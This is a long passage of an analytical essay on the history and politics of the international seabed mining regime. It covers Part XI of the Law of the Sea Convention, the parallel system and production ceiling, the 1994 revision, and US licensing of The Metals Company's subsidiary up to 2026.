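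The developing states had a strong case. No state had voted against the common heritage principle in 1970, and joint owners can normally expect a say in how someone uses their property. If the Authority gave licences to whoever applied first, companies from perhaps half a dozen countries would take the best sites. A poor country would have an equal right to apply, but if it learned to mine thirty years later, it would find only what those companies had left. Several of the leading countries also owed part of their wealth to empires they had only recently given up.

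Royalties would not have fixed this. Oil-producing countries had relied for decades on payments from foreign companies that controlled the technology, the accounts and much of the market, and in the 1970s many of these countries took over their oilfields. An Authority that ran a mine would learn what mining cost, so it could better tell when a company was understating its profits. It could also train engineers from countries that had no mining companies of their own.

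Some developing countries stood to lose income as well. Mero calculated that mining enough nodules to meet all American demand for nickel would also produce twice as much cobalt as the United States used. Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was the world's largest cobalt producer. Its exports would have had to compete with cobalt from a seabed that it partly owned but could not reach. *The New International Economic Order and the Law of the Sea* (Borgese 1976) treated the conference as part of poor countries' wider campaign to change the terms of world trade. Kurt Waldheim, the UN Secretary-General, had told delegates that a fast-growing population made it necessary to manage the sea's resources equitably as well as efficiently.

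Industrial states replied that a company would not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a mine if, after it had done the exploring, a political body could refuse it a site. They also feared that an international monopoly would hold back metal to raise prices, as the oil exporters had just done with oil. According to a United Nations record of the seabed committee's discussions, the American delegate, Leigh Ratiner, accepted that poor countries with mines on land might need help if seabed production clearly harmed them, but also wanted consumers protected against artificial price increases.

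Neither side could get much without the other. The developing states had the votes, but hardly any of them had the technology. The banks of the companies that did have it wanted a title that other countries would respect. According to a statement to the committee, in another United Nations paper, "pragmatism has prevailed over idealism", and the Authority would have to deal with those who possessed the equipment.

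### How the parallel system worked

The compromise, which US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger promoted in 1976, was to allow both kinds of mining. Companies and states would mine under contract, and so would the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise. To give the Enterprise somewhere to mine, each applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority would then choose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or developing states, and the applicant would mine the other.

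Suppose a company finds nodules worth $2 billion after costs. If it divides the area into two sites worth $1 billion each, it keeps $1 billion whichever one the Authority picks. If the sites are instead worth $1.4 billion and $600 million, the Authority takes the better one, and the company gets $400 million less than it would have from an equal split. Parents use the same rule when they let one child cut a cake and the other choose.

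To choose well between the two sites, the Authority had to be able to tell them apart. The text adopted by the United Nations conference therefore required the applicant to hand over all its data on both, including maps, samples, and the abundance and metal content of the nodules. The Authority had 45 days to choose, or 90 if it asked an expert to check that the data were complete. If neither side knew which site was better, each had an even chance of getting it. False data were the greater danger, because a company that understated the richer site's value could steer the Authority towards the poorer one.

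The parallel system reduced the advantage of arriving first. For every site that a company won, everyone else got one of equal estimated value, with a survey that the company had paid for. A company that explored ten times as fast as its rivals would also fill the reserve ten times as fast. But the reserve was worth little to countries that couldn't mine it, and much of the remaining text was meant to ensure that somebody could mine it.

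### Part XI as adopted

The seabed rules form Part XI of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, and most of the figures in this section come from the Convention's annexes. A 1994 agreement later removed or rewrote many of the terms described below. The basic principles survived and appear in the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025). The Convention calls the international seabed "the Area". All rights in its resources belong to mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority acts. Nobody can acquire rights to minerals from the Area except under Part XI. This rule also covers metal that a company has already brought to the surface, whereas the Outer Space Treaty has no rule for extracted material.

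**The Authority.** Every party to the Convention belonged to the Authority and had one vote in its Assembly, which decided matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. A Council of 36 members ran it from day to day. Half the Council's seats went to particular interests, such as large consumers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining, exporters of the same metals mined on land, and developing states with special needs. The remaining seats were divided among the world's regions. Depending on the subject, the Council needed a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or consensus to make a decision. Sharing out the revenue and making the mining rules required consensus.

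A qualified company had more protection than these arrangements suggest. If a technical commission recommended its plan, the Council could reject it only by consensus, and the company's own government did not take part in that decision. A negative recommendation was a much greater threat to the plan, because the Council needed a three-quarters majority to overturn it.

**The Enterprise**, the Authority's mining company, was to receive enough money to explore and mine one site, and to transport, process and sell the metal. Governments would lend half of this without interest and guarantee commercial loans for the rest, in proportion to their contributions to the UN budget. The United States then paid a quarter of that budget. If it had joined and the first mine had cost $1 billion, it would have lent about $125 million and guaranteed another $125 million. The Enterprise could also keep all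 its net income for up to ten years after it started production, while private miners paid the Authority.

Under the technology transfer rules, every contractor had to promise to sell the technology it used to the Enterprise, on fair and reasonable commercial terms, if the Enterprise couldn't find an equivalent on the open market. A developing state that wanted to mine a reserved site could ask for the same. If the technology belonged to another firm, the contractor had to get that firm's written promise to make it available, or stop using it in the Area. These duties lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

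The Enterprise would have had to pay, and arbitrators could settle disputes over the price. Even so, a supplier with a valuable patent might well prefer not to sell to seabed miners at all. The developing states answered that a reserved site was useless if the only suppliers able to build the equipment could refuse to sell it.

**The production ceiling.** For an interim period of up to 25 years, beginning five years before the first commercial production, a ceiling on nickel limited output from nodules. Land-based producers, including Canada, had pressed for protection of this kind. The ceiling for any year was the growth in world nickel demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth since then:

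ceiling in year *t* = (*N*₀ − *N*₋₅) + 0.6 × (*N*ₜ − *N*₀)

Here *N*₀ is world nickel consumption in the last year before seabed production, *N*₋₅ is consumption five years earlier, and *N*ₜ is consumption in the year in question. All three come from a trend line fitted to the latest 15 years of data. If the trend grew by less than 3% a year, the formula used 3% instead, but seabed output still could not exceed the total actual growth in demand since the starting year.

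Suppose *N*₋₅ is 700,000 tonnes and consumption grows by 3% a year. By the last year before mining, consumption has reached about 811,000 tonnes, and the increase of 111,000 is the first part of the ceiling. In the first year of mining, 60% of that year's growth adds 15,000, which brings the ceiling to 126,000 tonnes. The rules reserved 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise and capped any single operation at 46,500, so there would have been room for almost two other mines of the largest size. By the tenth year, the ceiling would have been about 279,000 tonnes, enough for the Enterprise and five other mines of that size.

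Existing mines would thus have kept their current sales and 40% of later growth. The ceiling limited the seabed's share of the market, and it would have risen quickly if demand had surged. It did little by itself to divide production between countries. When applicants asked for more than the ceiling allowed, the Authority was to favour, among others, those that had already invested the most, but it also had to prevent monopoly and give rejected applicants priority in the next round.

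**Limits on sites per state.** A separate rule limited how much of the Area one country's companies could take. The Authority could refuse a nodule site if the sponsoring state already held 2% of all the seabed that was neither reserved nor closed to mining. A second test prevented a state from collecting neighbouring sites in the richest region. The Authority drew a circle of 400,000 square kilometres, about 357 kilometres in radius, around the proposed site, and could refuse the site if it and the state's existing ones together came to more than 30% of that area, or 120,000 square kilometres.

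These limits applied to states, so a country couldn't avoid them by setting up more companies. When several states sponsored a consortium, each state's share of the site counted towards its limit. France and the Soviet Union, which had advanced programmes, had worried about American companies taking the best sites. Because a limit on area works however fast the leader moves, this is one of the more relevant parts of Part XI for space. But the Authority could approve a site above the limit if it decided that this would not create a monopoly or shut other states out.

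**The review conference.** Fifteen years after commercial production began, the parties were to meet and decide whether the system had worked, including whether it had prevented monopoly and shared the benefits fairly. If they had not agreed on changes after five years, three-quarters of them could adopt amendments during the following twelve months. These amendments would bind every party, including those that had voted against them, one year after three-quarters had ratified them. They would not affect existing contracts. Under the Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. The seabed rules therefore asked governments to agree in advance to amendments they had not yet seen.

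### Fees, profit shares and the MIT model

Nobody knew how profitable nodule mining would be, so the two sides argued about payments from very different guesses. Developing states tended to expect large profits and wanted substantial payments early. The companies described a risky business with thin margins. India proposed that companies pay $60 million per site before they began mining, while the United States wanted no initial fee.

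According to James Sebenius, a member of the American delegation, a computer model helped end this dispute. Engineers and economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. D. Nyhart, had built it in 1978 to estimate the costs and returns of a nodule mine. Users could enter fees and royalties, change the metal prices or construction costs, and see how the company's rate of return changed. Delegates from both sides gradually accepted the model as a reasonably neutral guide.

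The Indian delegate learned from the model that a large payment about five years before the first revenue could make a mine unworkable because of interest. At 15% a year, $60 million paid five years early costs as much as $121 million paid when sales begin. But the Americans, who had relied heavily on the companies for information, learned that a mine could afford some initial fee, and both sides shifted their positions.

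The conference settled on $500,000 to process an application and $1 million a year until production started. After that, the miner could choose between two ways of paying. One was a charge on the market value of its metal, at 5% for the first ten years and 12% afterwards. The other was a smaller charge of 2%, rising to 4%, plus a share of the net proceeds from mining. That share depended on how well the mine was doing:

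| Part of the year's return on investment | Authority's share before the miner recovers its costs | Authority's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 35% | 40% |
| 10% to 20% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Above 20% | 50% | 70% |

The miner had recovered its costs once it had earned back its development spending plus 10% annual interest. The rates, which look very high, applied only to profit from mining itself, not from transport or processing. For a company that did all three and produced mainly nickel, copper and cobalt, mining accounted for at least a quarter of the profit.

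Suppose such a company spent $200 million developing the mine itself and has a very good year, with net proceeds of $200 million from sales of $400 million. A quarter of the proceeds, $50 million, counts as coming from mining, which is a 25% return on the cost of developing the mine. In the early period the Authority takes 35% of the first $20 million, 42.5% of the next $20 million and 50% of the last $10 million, or $20.5 million. The 2% charge adds $8 million, bringing the total to $28.5 million. In a similar year after the company had recovered its costs, the total would be $41 million. If the company had chosen the simple charge, it would have paid $20 million in an early year and $48 million in a late one.

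A sliding scale was useful because the two sides didn't have to agree on a forecast. The companies would pay little if margins were as thin as they expected, and the Authority would collect a good deal if the developing states were right. The model helped produce an agreement, but nobody tested the schedule on a real mine, so the model can't be credited with predicting profits. The Authority evidently still found the approach useful, since it later commissioned a new MIT model to help design its payment system (International Seabed Authority, 2022).

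### The early investors and the vote of April 1982

By 1980 most of the treaty text was ready, and many delegates expected to finish the following year. In March 1981 the new Reagan administration announced a review of the whole draft and replaced the senior American negotiators. Congress had passed a law in 1980 to license American seabed miners while the talks continued, so the United States had an alternative to a treaty.

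In January 1982 Reagan listed what would have to change. He argued that the production ceiling would deter mining, that the Enterprise had privileges that could let it drive private companies out, and that the rules did not sufficiently guarantee those companies access to sites. He also said that America's influence in the Authority didn't match its economic weight or expected payments. He objected to compulsory technology transfer, and to the possibility that seabed revenue would reach national liberation movements. The text gave some support to this last complaint, since it required the Authority, when sharing out the benefits, to consider the needs of peoples who had not yet attained self-government.

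The objection to the review conference was the hardest to answer. The American constitution requires the Senate's consent to treaties, and Part XI would have let other countries amend this one without that consent. The complaint about access was weaker, because the Council could not easily reject a plan that the technical commission had approved. It still had some force, since the United States could not control who sat on the commission.

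The conference made several late concessions. It guaranteed a Council seat to the largest consumer of seabed metals, in practice the United States, and raised the majority for review amendments from two-thirds to three-quarters. It also adopted a resolution to protect companies and states that had already spent heavily. Investors from France, Japan, India and the Soviet Union could qualify, as could four consortia of mainly Western companies, if they had spent at least $30 million by the start of 1983. Developing states had until 1985. Each investor could register one exploration area of up to 150,000 square kilometres and had to give back half of it in stages over eight years.

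A registered investor had the exclusive right to explore its area. When the Authority allocated production, the investor ranked behind the Enterprise but ahead of later applicants. It still had to offer a second site for the reserve. In effect, the conference recognised early investors' head start but limited its size and made them share what they had found. Investors could get this protection only through a state that had signed the Convention, which put pressure on governments to join.

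This did not satisfy the United States, whose delegation asked for a vote. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the Convention by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against, as did Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, whose reasons were mostly unconnected with mining. Britain, West Germany, Italy and several other Western European countries abstained, while France and Japan voted in favour. The Soviet Union and most of its allies also abstained, complaining that the early-investor terms favoured Western companies.

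Many developing states felt that the United States had broken a bargain. They had accepted private mining as part of a package that also secured passage through straits for the naval powers. The American government now proposed to rely on the rules it liked as customary law without accepting the rest. In December 1982, 119 delegations signed the Convention in Montego Bay, Jamaica, but the United States, Britain and West Germany did not. The Convention needed sixty ratifications to enter into force, which the developing states could provide by themselves. However, they could not supply the technology the Enterprise needed, and without the United States the Enterprise would lack about a quarter of its planned loans and guarantees.

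## The 1994 revision of the seabed regime

Ratifications of the Convention came slowly after 1982, almost all from developing countries. By 1990 the total was nearing the sixty needed for the treaty to take effect. Once it did, its members would have to pay for an Authority, a tribunal of 21 judges and eventually a mining company, without money from the countries that usually paid most of the bills. Most industrial states had signed but were withholding ratification, according to *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*.

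Governments therefore rewrote the mining rules before the treaty came into force. The new version gave the United States most of what it had asked for in 1982, but the United States still hasn't joined.

### Why governments reopened the treaty

Seabed mining had become much less attractive by 1990. Metal markets had been depressed for a decade or more, private investment had almost stopped, and diplomats expected commercial mining to begin some time in the twenty-first century. The International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues Relating to the Deep Seabed Mining* (2002), a collection of papers from the talks, gives these reasons. Developing states had less reason to insist on a large share of revenue that might not arrive for decades.

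The end of the Cold War also helped, as did a general move towards markets, which made a mining company owned by all of humanity look dated. But neither can be the whole explanation. Chile's delegate said that the Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the United Nations, had offered as early as 1987 to discuss the obstacles to ratification with any interested country.

Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the UN Secretary-General, began informal talks in July 1990 with about thirty states, including the United States, which was sceptical at first. Britain listed seven problems with the seabed rules, and by the second meeting there were nine, many of them from Reagan's list. Delegates later dropped one of the nine, the environment, because they no longer thought it controversial, though it is controversial now.

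The talks took fifteen rounds over four years. Nobody kept official records, so delegates could try out ideas without committing their governments. In August 1993 a group from eleven countries, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Nigeria, circulated an anonymous draft known as the "boat paper", which became the basis of the final text. The sixtieth ratification arrived that November and gave the negotiators a deadline, because the Convention would now take effect on 16 November 1994 with or without a revision.

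### An "implementation" agreement that overrides the treaty

Some sixty states had already ratified the Convention, and if only some of them accepted an ordinary amendment, there would be two sets of rules for the same seabed. The negotiators instead wrote a separate treaty, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). Under Article 2, the Agreement prevails wherever it conflicts with Part XI, and its annex lists many articles of the Convention that "shall not apply".

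The 1982 mining terms never operated for most members, because several clauses in the Agreement encouraged states to accept the new terms rather than only the old ones. Any state that ratified the Convention after the Agreement was adopted automatically accepted both, and no state could join the Agreement without joining the Convention. A state that had already ratified the Convention could sign the Agreement under a simplified procedure, which bound it after a year unless it objected. States that voted for the Agreement would apply it provisionally from the day the Convention took effect, unless they opted out.

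The Agreement needed the consent of forty states to enter fully into force. Seven of them had to come from a list of states with early investments in seabed mining, and five of those seven had to be developed countries. Iran complained that five was too few, because other major industrial countries could still stay out.

### What changed, and who gained

| Subject | 1982 terms | 1994 terms | Main gainers |
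|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Contractors had to sell it to the Enterprise, or to a developing state mining a reserved site, if the buyer couldn't find it on the open market | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures, and the Authority may ask contractors and their governments to help | Companies with valuable technology |
| Production | A ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling, but world trade rules limit subsidies | Seabed miners and buyers of metal |
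| The Enterprise | Government loans and guarantees for its first mine, and up to ten years without payments to the Authority | No required government funding, joint ventures to begin with, and the same duties as other contractors | Rich countries' taxpayers and competing miners |
| Council voting | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus where possible, otherwise usually two-thirds with no group of states opposed | Large consumers, investors and exporters, and developing states as a bloc |
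| Payments | $500,000 to apply, $1 million a year until production, then a detailed schedule | $250,000 to apply for exploration or mining, no annual fee until production, and rates to be set later | Companies still exploring |
| Review | A conference 15 years after mining began, at which three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments | A review at any time, but amendments must go through the Council | States with Council seats |

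The voting rules were among the hardest to negotiate. The Council still had 36 members, but the Agreement divided most of them into four "chambers": one for four large consumers of the metals, one for four large investors in seabed mining, one for four large exporters, and one for the developing states elected to the remaining seats. A measure now fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three investor states can therefore defeat a measure that the other 33 members support, and a majority of the developing states' chamber can also block decisions.

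One of the four consumer seats is reserved for the country that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, which was the United States, if it wants the seat. Because the rule fixes the date, China could not take the seat by overtaking the American economy later.

The chambers also make it hard to reject a mine. If the technical commission recommends a company's plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. Two of the four investor states could save the plan by voting for it, since a 2–2 split is not a majority. If the Council makes no decision within 60 days, the plan normally counts as approved. The 1982 rules protected contractors even more, since rejecting a recommended plan took consensus. But the new rules help contractors when the commission advises against a plan, because the Council can now approve it with a two-thirds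 majority instead of three-quarters, as long as no chamber objects.

The 1994 revision removed the ceiling on seabed production that had protected existing mines on land. In return, exporters got rules against subsidised seabed metal, and developing countries whose economies suffered from seabed mining could apply to an assistance fund. But the fund can draw only on voluntary contributions and on whatever the Authority has left from miners' payments after covering its own costs. A country such as Zaire therefore had little prospect of help until seabed mining began, and even then the amount would depend on how profitable the mining was.

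The revision kept the reserved sites in a weaker form. A company that gives the Authority a site now has the first right to develop it jointly with the Enterprise. If the Enterprise doesn't apply to mine the site within 15 years, the company can apply for it, as long as it offers the Enterprise a partnership. The company may therefore get much of the reserved site as well as its own. The 15 years don't begin until the Enterprise operates independently of the Authority's staff, and in August 2026 RIFS still described the Enterprise as in development.

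Iran had predicted something like this. Its delegate told the Assembly that the main way to put common heritage into effect was for the Enterprise to compete on equal terms as a full mining company, which it could hardly do without loans or a guaranteed share of production. The reply was that an Enterprise with rich partners might mine something, while one that depended on loans from states that had refused to join would not. The Enterprise has never mined anything, so neither side has been proved right.

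Abolishing the review conference resolved much of the American constitutional objection. Amendments to Part XI can still bind every party once three-quarters have ratified them, but they first need consensus in the Council, where the United States would have a guaranteed seat and could therefore veto any amendment. Critics could still object that the president's representative would decide whether to use that veto, and that the Senate would have no vote on an amendment the representative allowed through.

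### What survived

The common heritage principle survived, and so did the Authority's control over access to the minerals.

The Agreement also kept the limits on how much of the seabed one state's companies can hold, although it removed the rules for choosing between competing applicants. None of the nine disputed issues concerned these limits. Industrial states strongly opposed subsidising a competitor, selling it technology and restricting output, but they apparently accepted a cap on their own share of sites. They may have accepted it because no country expected to reach the cap soon, so their acceptance is only modest evidence that a fast-moving leader would accept a cap in space.

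The revised version also leaves many more decisions for later. The delegates thought it unwise to write detailed payment rules before mining was close, so they replaced the royalty tables with principles, such as that rates should be fair to both sides and similar to those for comparable mines on land. This avoided another argument over profits nobody could forecast, but it also put off deciding how much money there would be to share.

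To prevent indefinite delay, the Agreement lets any state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract ask the Council to finish the mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider a pending application and provisionally approve it under whatever rules and principles exist. The question of whether the Council could still refuse such an application became important only after a state first used the clause in 2021.

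### The vote, and who joined

The General Assembly adopted the Agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with Colombia, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Russia, Thailand and Venezuela abstaining (UN General Assembly, *101st Meeting*, 1994). Russia objected to paying for an Authority that would have no real work for at least 15 years. It also argued that seabed minerals were open to all states equally, so no group of states could control what the others did. The Group of 77 immediately rejected this, insisting that mining could take place only under the Convention and the Agreement. After four years of talks, governments still had not settled what common heritage meant.

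Mexico, the third country to ratify the Convention, voted in favour but refused to sign. Its delegate pointed out that the industrial states had got their changes without committing to join, and said Mexico would sign only when it saw better evidence that they would join.

Most of them joined the Convention. Australia and Germany did so in October 1994, Italy and India followed in 1995, France, China and Japan in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. The United Nations' *General Assembly Calls on States to Become Parties* (1995) reported that an Assembly resolution urging the remaining states to join passed in December 1995 by 132 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The Agreement entered fully into force on 28 July 1996, according to the United Nations' treaty status list, *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). The Authority now has 171 member states, plus the European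 Union.

### Why the United States stayed out

The United States signed the Agreement in July 1994, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention that October. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can always block it. In November the Republicans won control of the Senate. Jesse Helms, who became chairman of its Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the Convention and never held hearings on it. The United States took part in the Authority as a provisional member until that status expired in November 1998.

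Under later chairmen, the committee approved the Convention by 19 to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, with support from the Bush administration and the Navy. The full Senate did not vote either time. Supporters tried again in 2012, but 34 senators declared their opposition, the minimum needed to defeat it.

By then most of the objections concerned sovereignty and money. One opponent claimed, in a statement to Congress printed just before law professor Bernard H. Oxman's testimony (*Statement of Bernard H. Oxman*), that the Authority's jurisdiction extended beyond the deep seabed to vast areas of continental shelf. This was wrong. The 1994 Agreement limits the Authority to the powers that the Convention expressly gives it and any others needed to exercise them. The opponent had a point about money, though, because a country that extracts oil or minerals from its shelf more than 200 nautical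 miles from shore must eventually pay a small share of their value through the Authority. The 1994 revision did not change that rule because it lies outside Part XI.

So the changes satisfied the American negotiators and two successive presidents, but not the third of the Senate that could block the treaty.

### A rescue, or a reward for holding out?

Supporters thought the revision rescued a universal regime. In the UN General Assembly's *100th Meeting* (1994), Australia's delegate said it would make it possible for every country to take part. The membership figures support this view. Without a revision, the Convention would have taken effect for about sixty mostly poor states, while the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Japan had all passed laws allowing them to license seabed miners themselves. After the revision, all of these countries except the United States brought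 their miners under the Authority. Even an American company, Lockheed Martin, later explored the Pacific under contracts with the Authority, through a British subsidiary sponsored by Britain.

A less flattering interpretation is that countries with technology and money can reopen a bargain about sharing by waiting. This fits the changes in the text very well, since they met most of Reagan's main complaints. Investors that had stayed outside the 1982 arrangements lost very little. If their government certified that they had spent $30 million on exploration, they could get contracts on terms as good as those of the investors that had registered. The states that had ratified early got a weaker sharing scheme than the one they had approved.

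But waiting can't have been enough by itself. The United States made much the same demands in 1982, when its companies were more active, and got only a few late concessions. Over the next decade, mining came to look far off, and the developing states faced the prospect of running the regime without rich members. They lost little by giving up a ceiling on production, since nobody was producing anything.

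Space resources could become more valuable during a negotiation. Countries without the technology would then have more reason to insist on their share, but the leader could credibly threaten to start without them. That threat carried little weight in 1990 because hardly anyone wanted to mine the seabed. During an industrial explosion, the second effect would probably be stronger, because every year of argument would increase the leader's advantage.

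The two interpretations are compatible, since the industrial states joined largely because they had got what they were holding out for. The American case is a problem for both, because the regime never became universal and the United States didn't join despite obtaining the most concessions. Mexico had seen the weakness in the arrangement, since the concessions took effect whether or not the United States ratified. Negotiators on space could make some concessions conditional on ratification by the state they are meant to attract. That would stop a government from getting those concessions without joining, though it wouldn't stop one from mining anyway.

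Commercial mining hasn't begun, so there has been no revenue to divide under either version of the rules. The pressure on the regime has come from outside the Authority. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 the United States ordered its agencies to help companies mine the international seabed under American law.

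## Seabed mining outside the regime, 2021 to 2026

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, says it is ready to mine the deep seabed. It first relied on a small state's treaty rights to press the International Seabed Authority to finish its mining rules. When the Authority did not finish them, the company asked the United States for permission to mine the international seabed under American law. It hasn't mined commercially under either system, so nobody yet knows whether the shared regime will survive.

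### Nauru's deadline and the unfinished rules

The company explores through two subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). Their sites come from the areas that the parallel system reserved for developing states, so each subsidiary needs a developing state as its sponsor. NORI's sponsor is Nauru, a Pacific island of about 12,000 people whose government now calls it Naoero.

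In June 2021 Nauru told the Authority that NORI intended to apply to mine. This started a two-year deadline for finishing the rules, under a provision of the 1994 Agreement that no state had used before. The deadline passed in July 2023 with the rules unfinished. By then the Council had taken the view that nobody should mine commercially without rules, and it set itself a new target of 2025, which it also missed. NORI didn't apply, so the Council never had to decide whether it could refuse an application made before the rules were ready.

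The deadline was a weak threat because it put pressure only on members that feared what would happen once it passed. States that wanted no mining could let it pass and then argue about what the clause required.

In July 2026 the Council was working on the third version of a consolidated draft. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records progress on test mining and on rules against monopoly. Delegates still disagreed about how to price environmental damage and about the rights of coastal states. Some also doubted there would be much to share, because mining might earn the Authority "little money" and countries with mines on land would need compensation. RIFS expects the talks to continue into 2027.

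Forty-six countries, equal to about a quarter of the Authority's membership, want a moratorium or a precautionary pause until scientists know more about the deep sea. Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of Congo are among the latest to join, according to Greenpeace International (2026). Some of these countries also want to keep the option of mining. Germany supports a pause, but its federal geological institute renewed its nodule exploration contract at the July meeting.

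The delay hurts the regime as well as the companies. The International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026) notes that contractors were slowing their exploration and blaming the missing rules. The delay also gives a company that wants to leave the regime a respectable reason for doing so. Supporters of a pause can fairly reply that damage to the deep seabed may be irreversible, and that the science still has gaps, however impatient companies are.

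### The American law of 1980

Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in June 1980, while governments were still negotiating the Convention. The Act was meant as an interim law until the Convention replaced it, but it is still in force because the United States never ratified the Convention.

Under the Act, an American company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to explore the international seabed, and a permit to mine it commercially. Exploration licences last ten years and mining permits twenty, or longer if the mine is still producing. If two companies want the same site, priority goes to the one that first filed an adequate application. The Act sets environmental conditions, but it reserves no sites and doesn't limit how much of the seabed American companies can hold between them. Congress also imposed a tax of 0.75% of the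 minerals' value to build up a fund for sharing with other countries, but the tax expired in 1990 before anyone had paid it.

The United States does not claim to own any of this seabed. According to the U.S. Code, it is exercising jurisdiction over its own citizens and ships, and "does not thereby assert sovereignty" or exclusive rights over any area or resource. A government can likewise license its fishing boats on the open ocean without owning it. Congress later used similar wording in its space-mining law.

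The disclaimer makes the law easier to defend but the licence less valuable. NOAA can keep other Americans off a licensed site. If a Chinese ship arrived, the United States could ask it to show reasonable regard for the existing mine, but ordering it to leave would mean asserting the kind of exclusive right the United States had disclaimed.

Congress wanted other countries to respect American licences. The U.S. Code's *Reciprocating states* lets NOAA designate a foreign country as a reciprocating state if the State Department finds that the country's rules for its own miners are compatible with American ones. Each country then recognises the other's licences and keeps its companies away from those sites. Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan cooperated with the United States in this way in the 1980s. But all of them have since joined the Convention, which forbids its members to recognise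 seabed claims made outside it. An American licence therefore gives less protection from foreign companies than it did in 1984, when NOAA licensed four consortia, none of which ever mined commercially.

### The executive order and the steps at NOAA

In March 2025, while the Council was meeting in Jamaica, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary, TMC USA, would apply under the 1980 Act. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, responded that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

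On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on seabed minerals, the White House's *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025). The order cites the need for minerals from sources that foreign adversaries don't control, and directs the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NOAA, to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 Act. Trump didn't need a new law because that Act was still in force. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025), shows that the policy extends beyond national jurisdiction and is partly aimed at China.

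NOAA first checks that an application contains everything the Act requires, then publishes a notice, holds hearings and takes comments for 60 days. Before issuing a licence, it must also certify that the applicant meets the legal requirements.

TMC USA applied in July 2025 for two licences to explore in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In 2026 it submitted a consolidated application for both an exploration licence and a mining permit. NOAA published notice of that application in August, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). Combining the two stages mainly helps a company that already has survey data, because it can apply to mine without first completing a separate exploration period.

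American representatives told the Authority in July that publishing a notice was not an approval, and that NOAA had approved nothing. By the end of September, NOAA had certified an exploration application from TMC USA, the first certification under the Act since Trump took office. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) describes their allegation that NOAA withheld the studies of environmental effects and the evidence that the company qualified. The case concerns American rules on public participation. If the groups win, NOAA may have to repeat some steps, but the court need not decide who owns the nodules.

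On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). NOAA had not announced a decision by early December. Other companies are also applying to NOAA. On 4 December Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced that its exploration application had passed the agency's check for completeness.

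The United States also sold its first seabed mining leases in November. They cover federal waters off American Samoa, which are outside the Area. The United States has a coastal state's rights to the minerals there, and other countries have no share in them. A company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre, according to Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*. The sale came days after a court ruled against the process, as Euronews reported in *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026).

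### How one company can use both systems

The Metals Company can apply under American law while holding contracts with the Authority because it uses legally separate subsidiaries. NORI and TOML signed the contracts, while TMC USA, as an American company, can apply to NOAA. NOAA has no duty to enforce promises that TMC USA's sister companies made to the Authority, which the United States never joined.

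This arrangement gives the parent company two chances to mine. If the United States issues a permit, TMC USA can try to mine under it. If a court strikes down the permit, or customers won't buy the metal, the subsidiaries still hold their exploration contracts and could apply to the Authority to mine once it has rules for mining. Lockheed Martin did something similar with less publicity, keeping two of the 1984 American licences while its British subsidiary explored other sites under contract with the Authority.

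Greenpeace told the Council that TMC USA's exploration plan used data the subsidiaries had gathered in the area it was applying for, where only the subsidiaries had the right to explore. If so, work done under the Authority's contracts helped the company prepare to leave the regime. The standard contract makes a contractor responsible for people working or acting on its behalf, but it's far from clear that this covers a sister company. The Council is still negotiating how far a parent company should be liable and what counts as "effective control" of a contractor.

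Applications filed outside the Convention also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved sites, an area nearly the size of Austria, that the Authority is holding for the Enterprise. The parallel system set those sites aside for later arrivals, but American law gives priority to the first adequate application. Eden Charles, the Enterprise's interim head, told the Council that Arvid Pardo would be turning in his grave if others compromised the reserved areas.

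### The inquiry and the tribunal

In July 2025 the Council asked its Legal and Technical Commission to investigate contractors that might be breaking their obligations. The Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors in January 2026, and all of them replied that they had nothing to report. The Commission then selected two contractors, NORI and TOML, for further questions.

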